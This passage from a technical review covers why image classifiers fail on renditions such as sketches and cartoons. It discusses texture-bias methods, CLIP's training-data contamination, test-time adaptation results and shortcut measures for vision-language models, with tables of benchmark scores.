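| DeepAugment, resolution network | 71.9% | 25.8% | 25.1–26.1% | 27.5–37.4% |
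| Debiased | 74.0% | 27.2% | 26.9–27.7% | 20.1–36.3% |
| Stylised images only | 55.3% | 25.0% | 24.6–25.5% | 56.0–62.0% |
| InfoDrop | 72.9% | 22.7% | 22.3–23.2% | 13.1–23.8% |
| SagNet | 73.9% | 22.5% | 22.4–22.8% | 24.2–29.8% |
| pAdaIN | 73.0% | 21.5% | 21.2–21.8% | 13.3–25.0% |

The scores on ImageNet-R are lower than in other studies, probably because the networks could choose among all 1,000 classes instead of 200. The comparison between methods is still fair.

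On the line images, the ordinary network scored from 18% to 29% depending on the run. A researcher who trained one ordinary network and one with a new method could easily see a gain of several points by luck alone. The score also fluctuates during training, so the choice of when to stop can reverse the ranking of two methods.

Accuracy on ImageNet-R varies much less between runs. The runs of ordinary training differed by only one point, and all four methods that alter images beat every one of them by at least 1.8 points. The three methods that work inside the network brought no clear gain. Debiased training is the most attractive of the four successful methods because it also raised accuracy on ImageNet slightly.

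Kalischek and colleagues' main conclusion is that current methods fail to beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on texture-bias test sets. A method could still bring a reliable gain on ImageNet-R, because their procedure tests whether a method ranks higher across several test sets at once, and with few sets only a large difference in rank is significant. With eight methods and six sets, their follow-up test would require two methods' average ranks to differ by about 4.3 places out of a possible 7.

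### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of style transfer find the same trade-off as the early ones. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) compares networks trained on stylised photographs with networks trained on photographs cut into shuffled squares, which encourages them to rely on texture. Training on stylised photographs made both a ResNet-101 and a transformer more robust, but less accurate on the original photographs.

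*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that assign a class to every pixel of a picture. Repainting the training pictures raised shape bias and robustness to image damage but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Repainting only some of them gave a better balance between robustness and accuracy. A transformer's shape bias changed less because the transformer relied less on texture to begin with.

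Some newer methods barely raise accuracy on renditions. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reports that a ResNet-101 trained on 100 ImageNet classes scored 50.1% on ImageNet-R and 45.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. Two existing methods raised these scores by at most about 0.4 points, less than the difference between some of the ordinary training runs in *BiasBed*.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of over three points while studying the faint traces, invisible to people, that cameras and image files leave in a picture. Lens settings, resizing, sharpening and JPEG compression all affect the pixels. If photographs of one class tend to come from similar cameras or files, a network can use these traces as a shortcut for guessing the class.

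In ImageNet the link between class and JPEG settings is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). To test whether a network would exploit a stronger link, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one combination to each class, and varied how often the class's images used it. As the link grew stronger, ResNet-50s relied on it more as a shortcut. Their accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same artificial link.

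The researchers then tried to make networks less sensitive to such traces in ordinary ImageNet training. Their starting recipe already included RandAugment, which applies simple random alterations to images. Adding colour changes, conversion to grey and blur greatly reduced the sensitivity and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage rose by only 0.8 points.

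A gain of 3.2 points on ImageNet-R is larger than the spread of any method's runs in *BiasBed*, so it is probably real. But it doesn't show that camera traces caused errors on renditions. The same three alterations also remove colour and fine texture, and Hermann and colleagues found that colour distortion and blur raise a ResNet-50's shape bias. The network may have improved because its shape bias rose, or because grey, blurred photographs look more like drawings.

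A second experiment by Stojnić and colleagues tests the explanation more directly because it leaves the original network unchanged. They added one layer to the end of a trained network to hide the JPEG settings. They trained a separate classifier to identify the settings from the layer's output, and trained the layer to make that classifier fail while keeping the output close to the original network's.

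This extra layer raised accuracy on the rendition sets for many models, sometimes considerably. It helped most with models that were most sensitive to the traces, such as CLIP, and sometimes lowered accuracy for less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. That pattern is better evidence that the traces matter, but it isn't conclusive. JPEG compression also removes fine detail, so a layer that learns to ignore compression may also make the model rely less on fine texture.

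The 37.7% is well below the 46.8% that ResNet-50 had reached six years earlier with DeepAugment and AugMix on the same training photographs. Changing the backgrounds of training photographs raised accuracy by two to six points in networks trained without labels, but also fell short of 46.8%.

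## Are renditions still unfamiliar to models trained on web images?

Renditions are mostly familiar to models trained on web images. Web image collections contain millions of drawings, cartoons and paintings, so a model has usually been trained on many renditions before it is tested on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. When researchers removed the renditions from one such collection and trained on the rest, accuracy on rendition sets fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Training on some styles improves accuracy on others, but much less than training on the tested style itself.

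### A clue from Instagram

Hendrycks and colleagues noticed the problem when they introduced ImageNet-R in 2020. They tested pretraining, in which a network learns from a large collection of images before its final training on ImageNet. One collection was ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million photographs in 21,000 classes. Pretraining on it lowered a ResNet-50's error on renditions only slightly, from 63.9% to 62.8%.

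The other collection was about a billion Instagram pictures, labeled with their hashtags. Training on it lowered the error of a larger network, a ResNeXt, from 57.5% to 24.2%. This drop of 33.3 points (the paper's text mistakenly gives 37.5%) is more than three times that from using DeepAugment and AugMix together in the same network.

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that people post a lot of art on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's annotators had tried to keep art out. They said they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram model without examining its training images. But the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K, so the gain might have come from the number of images rather than their style.

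### How CLIP learns and classifies

The question became more pressing in 2021, when the company OpenAI released CLIP. It had trained the model on 400 million pictures from the web, along with the text that accompanied them. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the model, describes the training task as picking out the text that belongs to a picture from 32,768 candidates. In simplified form, it works like this:

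1. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, u, and another turns each text into a list of the same length, v.
2. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, u·v, for how well the picture and text match.
3. Training raises the score of each true pair relative to the scores of mismatched pairs. For picture i, it minimises the following loss, where the sum runs over all the candidate texts:

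loss = −log( e^(uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uᵢ·vⱼ) )

CLIP is trained with a matching loss, which compares each text with all the pictures. To classify an image, researchers write a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose text best matches the image. CLIP can therefore sort images into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels.

The 2021 results on renditions were far better than those of ImageNet models:

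| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, the best version | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version | 63.4% | 69.2% | 42.3% |

The best CLIP model was exactly as accurate as the ResNet-101 on ImageNet, but 51 points better on ImageNet-R and 35 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. Even the smaller version, which was 13 points worse on ImageNet, beat the ResNet-101 easily on both rendition sets. (CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because the 200 classes are easier.)

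OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" by adapting to one benchmark. As evidence, it fitted a new final layer to CLIP using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven test sets meant to measure robustness did not rise.

This is good evidence that some gains on ImageNet are specific to ImageNet. It does not show that CLIP can handle styles it has never seen, because nobody had checked which styles were in its training data. OpenAI reported that CLIP generalised poorly to kinds of images missing from that data. For example, it scored 88% on a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people.

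### Captions or images?

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, any of which might explain its results. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five candidates: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from text, the wording of the class descriptions, and the loss function. They judged each by effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images.

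To isolate the effect of text, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one network on the photographs and captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with their class labels.

Both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best network trained on captions got 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting with the trained text network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. So learning from captions doesn't by itself make a network good at sketches if the captions describe photographs.

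The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the images and dropping most of the language. They used SimCLR to train a network on about 15 million pictures from YFCC without their captions. CLIP training on the same pictures with captions does produce robust models. They then turned the network into a classifier using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class.

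This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Their effective robustness was similar. Neither rewording the class descriptions in more than a hundred ways nor training on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's brought any real gain.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes almost entirely from the training images. Captions help indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied web pictures without labelling them by hand. CLIP might have learned what a lighthouse looks like from a much wider range of photographs and generalised from them to drawings, which would be impressive, or its training images might simply have included drawings of lighthouses.

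### Removing near-copies of the test images

The simplest version of the second explanation is that CLIP had already seen the test images, or pictures very like them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the public LAION collection, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%.

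They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing a CLIP model's internal descriptions of them, which reflect both content and style. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This difference alone is weak evidence that the duplicates helped, since popular subjects with a conventional image are probably easier to recognise and also appear more often on the web.

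The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and trained new models:

1. Start with a version of LAION without most of its internal duplicates, about 200 million pictures, and add ImageNet's training photographs.
2. For each test image, find the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set.
3. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that photograph is.
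4. Train a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining pictures.

After this, the training data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

| Pictures removed from LAION | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
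| 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Retraining CLIP without the pictures most similar to the sketches lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only about 5 points. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, so the retrained CLIP was still some 30 points ahead. The researchers concluded that close similarity to the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage, and suggested that CLIP had learned features that generalise better because its training data was large and diverse.

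The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half doesn't follow, because the procedure left a great many drawings in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed close matches, such as other dog sketches, but could keep sketches of cats, horses and chairs. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that they hadn't removed every sketch because they would have needed a reliable way to detect sketches, and it was unclear what should count as one.

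### Removing the renditions

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built such a detector, the same software used to audit ImageNet-R for stray photographs. They wanted to measure the effect of domain contamination, where the training data contain images in the style of the test set, even if none is a copy of a test image. For example, a cartoon of a teapot in the training data contaminates a test on cartoons of dogs.

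The detector labelled 13.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures as renditions, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. At its strictest setting, which accepts only clear cases, it still found about 16 million renditions in LAION. The 2023 experiment removed pictures similar to all six test sets, but 11.8% of the remaining pictures were renditions, so the procedure had removed only about a fifth of the renditions.

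For the main experiment, the researchers divided LAION using the strict settings. They kept 57 million clearly natural images and 16 million clear renditions, and set aside everything else, including many good photographs that the software was less certain about. They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on several sets of 57 million images each. The sets needed to be the same size because a model trained on fewer images would generally do worse.

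The table shows the models' average accuracy on cleaned versions of the usual test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five non-photographic parts of DomainNet.

| Training data, 57 million images in each case | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
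| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions as when it was trained on a random sample of LAION. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions, while its accuracy on natural images fell by less than one percentage point. On the original, uncleaned test sets, the difference was a little smaller (22.0% against 40.7%).

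The mixtures are the most convincing part of the experiment because they differ from the natural set only in having clear renditions in place of some of the photographs, and that was enough to restore the lost accuracy. A random sample of LAION differs from the natural set in other ways too. It contains many ambiguous pictures, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements, and it might contain unusual but genuine photographs that the strict filter threw out.

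The researchers did not control which objects appear in each part, which may be a flaw. If people draw dragons and anchors more often than they photograph them, the renditions would also have added examples of those objects. But then we would expect a model trained only on the natural images to be noticeably worse at recognising photographs, at least for some classes, and on average it was slightly better. Any such effect is probably much smaller than the 22-point loss.

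Ambiguous images may also matter. The random sample probably had 8% to 14% clear renditions, compared with 23% in the mixture with 13 million, but the models trained on them did about equally well on renditions. The researchers expect pictures that combine natural and drawn elements to help a model considerably, but they did not test this.

ImageNet has some renditions of its own, so the same objection could apply to ImageNet models. To check, the researchers filtered ImageNet's training set down to about a million natural images and trained ResNet-50s on them. These models did about as well on renditions as ResNet-50s trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. The older ImageNet-R results therefore still measure what people thought they did, at least for models trained only on ImageNet.

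### How many renditions does a model need?

In further experiments, the researchers varied the proportions of renditions and natural images. They plotted accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions and chose the mixture farthest from the origin, which gives both kinds of image equal weight. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but the figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two agree only on 1:1. Most likely, one of them has the ratio reversed, but anyone choosing a mixture should check the plotted results first.

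They also added renditions step by step to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition test sets. So natural images do help a model classify renditions, but inefficiently, since a small number of renditions raised accuracy more than a much larger number of extra natural images.

More photographs alone evidently don't teach a classifier to rely on an object's shape instead of texture or scenery, at least at the scale of 57 million images. The model trained on that many natural images had more than 40 times as many as ImageNet's 1.3 million, with far more varied subjects, and still mislabelled over 80% of the cleaned renditions.

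### Learning sketches from other styles

Removing every rendition at once doesn't show whether a model has to see sketches to recognise sketches, or whether paintings and clip art would be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on data whose styles and classes they controlled. They started with the captioned ImageNet photographs from Fang and colleagues' study and the photographs from DomainNet, then added DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles or sketches.

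They always tested the models on the same 15 classes, including axes, bananas, lions and saxophones, but the models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. Random guessing would therefore be right about 0.3% of the time. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
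| Photographs and every style except the tested one | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Every style, but without the 15 tested classes in the tested style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Every style, including the tested classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

A model trained on every DomainNet style except sketches recognised 30.1% of the sketches. A model trained only on photographs recognised 19.5%, and one whose training included sketches of the tested classes recognised 44.3%. Training on the other styles therefore helped the model generalise to sketches, but it closed only a little over 40% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the one trained with sketches.

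The 44.3% is not an upper limit either. Kempf and colleagues kept the total number of training images roughly constant for each tested style, so including other styles left room for fewer sketches. A model trained only on photographs and sketches, including sketches of the tested classes, reached 50.3%.

The benefit depended heavily on the styles. Training on other styles hardly helped with infographics and didn't help with paintings at all, perhaps because many paintings are nearly as detailed as photographs. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art. Sketches and clip art both have outlines and flat areas, so a style can be partly familiar to a model even if it wasn't in the training data.

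A training set with more varied photographs and captions can still be contaminated with renditions. When Kempf and colleagues started from CC12M, a larger set of captioned web pictures, the model meant to be trained only on photographs scored 48.3% on sketches. Adding the other styles raised this only to 51.2%. The researchers attribute the high starting score to the many sketches and clip art images already in CC12M.

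### Why a few sketches can be worse than none

In the table above, the model that had seen sketches of other things did slightly worse on sketches of lions than the model that had seen no sketches (28.1% compared with 30.1%), although one would expect those sketches to help.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. Its training data included sketches of 330 classes but none of the other 15, so it could learn that a sketch always shows one of those 330. The test allowed all 345 classes as answers. The model would then favour an animal from the training sketches, such as a tiger, when shown a sketch of a lion, even if it would have recognised the lion in a photograph.

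To test this, they replaced the 330 classes of sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers, so the false rule could no longer lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, the best result for any model that had not seen sketches of the tested classes. In models trained only on photographs and sketches, the same replacement raised accuracy from 19.2% to 27.1%. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels were also open to this problem.

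The rise of about 8 points in both cases is good evidence for the shortcut. The evidence that partial exposure is worse than none is much weaker. The difference was only 2 points, and individual runs varied by about a point. It also reversed when the researchers used the loss function of SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP (26.1% without sketches, 27.5% with some), and when they started from CC12M.

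These results also help to explain why CLIP kept most of its accuracy in the 2023 experiment after near-copies were removed. Those models were trained without the pictures most similar to the test drawings but still had drawings of thousands of other things, much like the model that reached 36.9%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 models may have combined what they had learned about sketches in general with what they had learned about each object from photographs, which is often called compositional generalisation. If so, CLIP's ability to recognise new sketches is partly genuine, but it depends on having seen plenty of other sketches.

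### The failure on doodles

Doodles were an exception. DomainNet's doodles are very simple line drawings, often only a few strokes, and models that had not seen doodles of the tested classes recognised between 0.8% and 4.8% of them. Unreadable drawings don't explain these low scores, since one model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had seen, compared with 1.7% from the 15 classes whose doodles it had not seen.

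The researchers first suspected the captions. Half of the DomainNet captions used in training named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate category. They trained a new model with captions that never mentioned the style. Its final descriptions of doodles were much closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the missing classes fell further, to 0.7%.

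Kempf and colleagues then identified the units in the network that contributed most to the correct answer for each class and style, along with the strongest connections between those units, and compared these across styles. On one measure of similarity, doodles scored 0.218 against the other styles, which averaged 0.268 among themselves. Doodles also shared fewer important units with the other styles. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to process doodles largely separately, so what it had learned about lions from photographs and paintings did not help it recognize doodles of lions.

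This fits the results, but the evidence is a correlation from one unusual style, and the difference in similarity is modest. Models might process doodles separately because doodles have so little in common with photographs, in which case the separate processing would not be an independent cause of the failure.

### How far do these findings extend?

The most obvious doubt about the 2024 experiment is that a much larger set of photographs might teach a model to recognise renditions without training on any. OpenAI trained CLIP on seven times as many images as the experiment's largest models, and later developers have used billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reply that they saw no sign of this effect. They compared models trained on natural images with models trained on equally large random samples, from 4 million images up to 57 million. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-image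 models were about 40% as accurate as the others at every training-set size.

That argument is reasonable, but it covers only a 14-fold range, and all the models were fairly weak. Both models could also keep improving while the ratio stayed steady. Testing the argument at the scale of today's models would require several billion clearly natural images, and the strict filter kept fewer than three in ten of LAION's pictures.

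The researchers also used a single architecture and training method. To extend their results to others, they rely on Fang and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same images have similar effective robustness whatever their design. Kempf and colleagues checked this more directly, on a small scale, by repeating their experiments with two kinds of transformer. Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 5.9% to 8.2% in one and from 11.3% to 15.2% in the other.

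They found that classifiers trained on labels also improved with more styles, but CLIP models trained on the same images did consistently better, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. This fits poorly with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that language hardly matters. The difference doesn't affect the main point, since both kinds of model depended on the styles in their training data.

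The definition of "natural" is a more serious limitation, because the annotator sorted pictures mainly by texture. The experiment therefore shows that a model does badly on images with flat texture if it has hardly seen any. Cartoons, clip art and sketches largely fit that description, but the toys, sculptures and embroidery in ImageNet-R have realistic surfaces, so the models trained on "natural" images may well have seen thousands of teddy bears and statues. High-quality computer graphics also counted as natural.

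The filter's errors also make the experiment more likely to understate the effect of contamination than to exaggerate it. On a fresh sample of LAION, 95% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, so some drawings and borderline cases probably remained among the 57 million. Since even a few renditions help, a model that had seen none would probably score somewhat below 17.8%.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the training data of models like CLIP probably already included most existing test styles, and calls for harder tests that better reflect the unfamiliar images a model might face in use. It also proposes training CLIP further to recognise an image's style explicitly, so that it can separate style from object. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces an out-of-distribution test designed for models trained on web-scale data.

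## What can these sets still tell us about current models?

ImageNet-R can hardly separate the best models any more, because they all label about 96% of its pictures correctly. Top scores on ImageNet-Sketch are lower, at about 77%, although wrong labels and unclear drawings account for some of the remaining errors. Researchers now use both sets mainly to compare ways of adapting CLIP to the pictures it receives in use. These methods typically raise scores by about two points, and the gains reveal almost nothing about shortcuts. Tests that change one cue at a time are much better for studying shortcuts.

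### The best scores

A score depends on how the answer is chosen. A model like CLIP can compare a picture with the class names, or researchers can freeze a network and train a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's photographs. DINOv3 needs such a classifier because it learned from images alone. In the table, the scores based on class names come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced Meta's PEcore models, and the rest come from *DINOv3* (2025).

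| Model | How it chooses an answer | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa, a Google model from 2022 | Class names | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Class names | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| PEcore G | Class names | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| PEcore G | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
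| DINOv3 | Classifier trained on ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |

*SigLIP 2* (2025) itself compares models on sets of photographs, so the PEcore team ran that model on the renditions.

Training a classifier on ImageNet raised PEcore G's accuracy on photographs by 3.9 points but lowered it by 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and 4.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. The two papers may have handled ImageNet-R's 200 classes differently, which could explain the drop there but not the similar drop on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes. More likely, accuracy fell because the new classifier had learned each class only from photographs. OpenAI saw something similar when it fitted a new final layer to CLIP. It is therefore unfair to DINOv3 to compare its 91.1% on ImageNet-R with the 96.5% that PEcore G scored without a trained classifier. When both models use one, DINOv3 is only about a point behind.

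DINOv3 also shows that a model can do well on renditions without learning from captions. It beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by only about a point on ImageNet, but made much larger gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where DINOv2 had scored 81.1% and 65.4%. Different training images could explain those larger gains as well as a better method could.

The top scores on renditions have barely moved since CoCa, but scores on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in odd positions, rose from 82.7% for CoCa to 88.2% for PEcore G. Papers on newer models don't always include tests on renditions. *TIPSv2* (2026), for example, measures classification from class names on ImageNet alone.

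### How much room is left?

PEcore G gets about 1,050 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 pictures wrong. If 1% of the pictures had wrong labels, those labels could account for nearly 30% of the model's errors, and at 2% they could account for more than half.

The true rate of wrong labels in ImageNet-R is uncertain. For comparison, two judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* checked samples from several sets of difficult images. Both considered the label wrong for 30.5% of a sample from ImageNet-Hard that combined sketches, ObjectNet photographs and pictures from three smaller sources, but for only 4.0% of the ImageNet-A sample. Some of the same researchers built ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and they checked ImageNet-R by hand, so its labels are probably fairly good. They may still not be good enough to rank two models that both score about 96%.

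ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room for real improvement. PEcore G misclassifies 23.5% of its images, or about 12,000 drawings. If 30% of those had wrong labels, about the same share as in the mixed sample from ImageNet-Hard, bad labels would explain about 7 of the 23.5 points. This is a rough guess, since that sample was only partly sketches and ImageNet-Hard collects images that other models misclassified.

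Overlapping classes cause further errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a finding that roughly 20% of ImageNet's photographs have more than one valid label. This can happen more easily with a photograph of several objects than with a sketch on blank paper, but any classes that overlap in ImageNet also overlap in ImageNet-Sketch. Sketches may also leave out details that distinguish classes, such as the coat that identifies a dog's breed.

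Labels probably don't explain most of the gap, though. With the trained classifier, PEcore G scored 90.4% on ImageNet's photographs under a revised set of labels, and 71.9% on the sketches. To find the highest achievable accuracy on the sketches, researchers would have to ask people who know all 1,000 classes to label them, because the human results from Geirhos and colleagues use only 16 broad categories.

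### Adapting CLIP at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the pictures it meets in use, without their correct labels. One of the best-known methods for CLIP, called TPT, handles each picture separately:

1. Make many altered copies of the picture, for example by cropping it at random.
2. Classify every copy and keep only those on which CLIP is confident.
3. Average the predictions for these copies, which gives a probability p for each class.
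4. Adjust the text that accompanies the class names so that the averaged prediction becomes more decisive. In mathematical terms, this lowers the entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability.
5. Classify the picture with the adjusted text, then undo the adjustment before the next picture.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods in the same software and sorts them into three families. Some, like TPT, adjust part of the model. Others leave the model unchanged but use a record of earlier test pictures to help classify later ones. The rest use only the current picture, for example by classifying altered copies of it and taking a vote among the confident predictions.

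These are results for CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the smaller versions:

| Method | What it does | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPT | Adjusts the text around the class names | 68.9% | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| TPS | Adjusts CLIP's description of each class directly | 70.3% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| TDA | Compares the picture with earlier, confidently classified ones | 68.4% | 75.1% | 48.6% |
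| OnZeta | Estimates how common each class is from earlier predictions | 71.1% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| BCA | Updates its estimates of each class and how common it is | 68.1% | 75.3% | 35.8% |
| ZERO | Lets confident copies vote | 68.9% | 76.7% | 47.7% |

Of the 23 methods, TPS did best on ImageNet-R and OnZeta on ImageNet-Sketch. The median gain was 2.2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Four methods lowered accuracy on sketches, including BCA, which lowered it by 10 points.

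Huang and colleagues found that the gains come mostly from having enough altered copies and discarding the doubtful ones. Adjusting the model more heavily is a poor use of time. In one experiment, making twenty adjustments per picture instead of one raised TPT's accuracy by about 4 points but took 15 times as long. Carrying the adjustments over from picture to picture was worse still. When the model was never reset, early mistakes reinforced themselves until accuracy fell to about 3%.

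A newer method makes use of the whole test set. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *GATE*, run CLIP over all the unlabelled pictures first. For each class, they select up to 20 pictures that CLIP assigns to it most confidently and summarise what these look like. They make a second summary from several written descriptions of the class. They then compare every picture with both summaries:

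combined score = (1 − ω) × match with the descriptions + ω × match with the selected pictures

The weight ω is at most 0.5 and is lower for classes with few or doubtful pictures. Adding this combined score to CLIP's original one raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.4% on ImageNet-R and from 46.0% to 51.0% on ImageNet-Sketch.

GATE beat the seven other methods in its own comparison, which did not include TPS or OnZeta. OnZeta's sketch score in the controlled study is about a point higher than GATE's, from almost the same starting accuracy. GATE also has an advantage over methods that process one picture at a time, because it uses the whole collection. Waiting for the whole collection is reasonable when sorting an archive, but a robot has to identify pictures as they arrive.

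All these gains are small compared with the effect of better pretraining. PEcore B, whose image network is about the same size as this CLIP model's, scores 88.7% on ImageNet-R and 66.1% on ImageNet-Sketch without any adaptation.

### Do small gains say anything about shortcuts?

A two-point gain on ImageNet-R is usually too large to be sampling error, but it may come from tuning. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, changed accuracy by up to 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. A researcher who tuned a new method more carefully than the methods it was compared with could easily produce a two-point lead.

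A genuine gain is also weak evidence about shortcuts, because most of these methods don't change the image network. TPT and GATE change only how CLIP gets from the network's output to a class, so the network still detects the same textures and outlines. An improvement may show that the network's output already held useful information about the rendition, much as Singer and colleagues found when they retrained only the later layers of VGG-16.

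The same methods help almost as much on photographs as on the rendition sets, with a median gain of 1.7 points on ImageNet, so little of the benefit is specific to renditions. OnZeta may do well on sketches because ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings of nearly every class. A method can exploit this balance by correcting for classes that CLIP predicts too often, without getting better at recognising drawings.

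Researchers could make these comparisons more informative by running a cue test before and after adaptation. If weakening texture in photographs reduced the adapted model's accuracy less than the original's, that would be some evidence that the model had become less dependent on texture, which a higher rendition score alone would not provide.

### Models that answer questions

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Testing them for shortcuts requires a different design, and Mohammad and Younis (2026) provide a good one in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. They asked 40 open models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They wanted to use the cues each model relies on to predict which model would do best on a new collection.

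To measure reliance on the scene, they erased an object but left the things that usually go with it. They might remove a keyboard from a desk, for example, and leave the mouse and monitor. They then asked two questions about the edited picture, one about the erased object and one about an unrelated object that was also absent:

reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

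Both questions use the same picture, so damage from the editing should affect them about equally. For a new collection, the predicted error is:

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of questions on which the scene misleads

Which of two models is better can depend on how often the scene misleads. In an invented example, model A gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong and has a reliance of 40 points, while model B gets 10% wrong and has a reliance of 10 points. If the scene misleads on 2% of the questions in a collection, A is better, with a predicted error of about 6% compared with 10% for B. If it misleads on 80%, B is better, at 18% compared with 37% for A.

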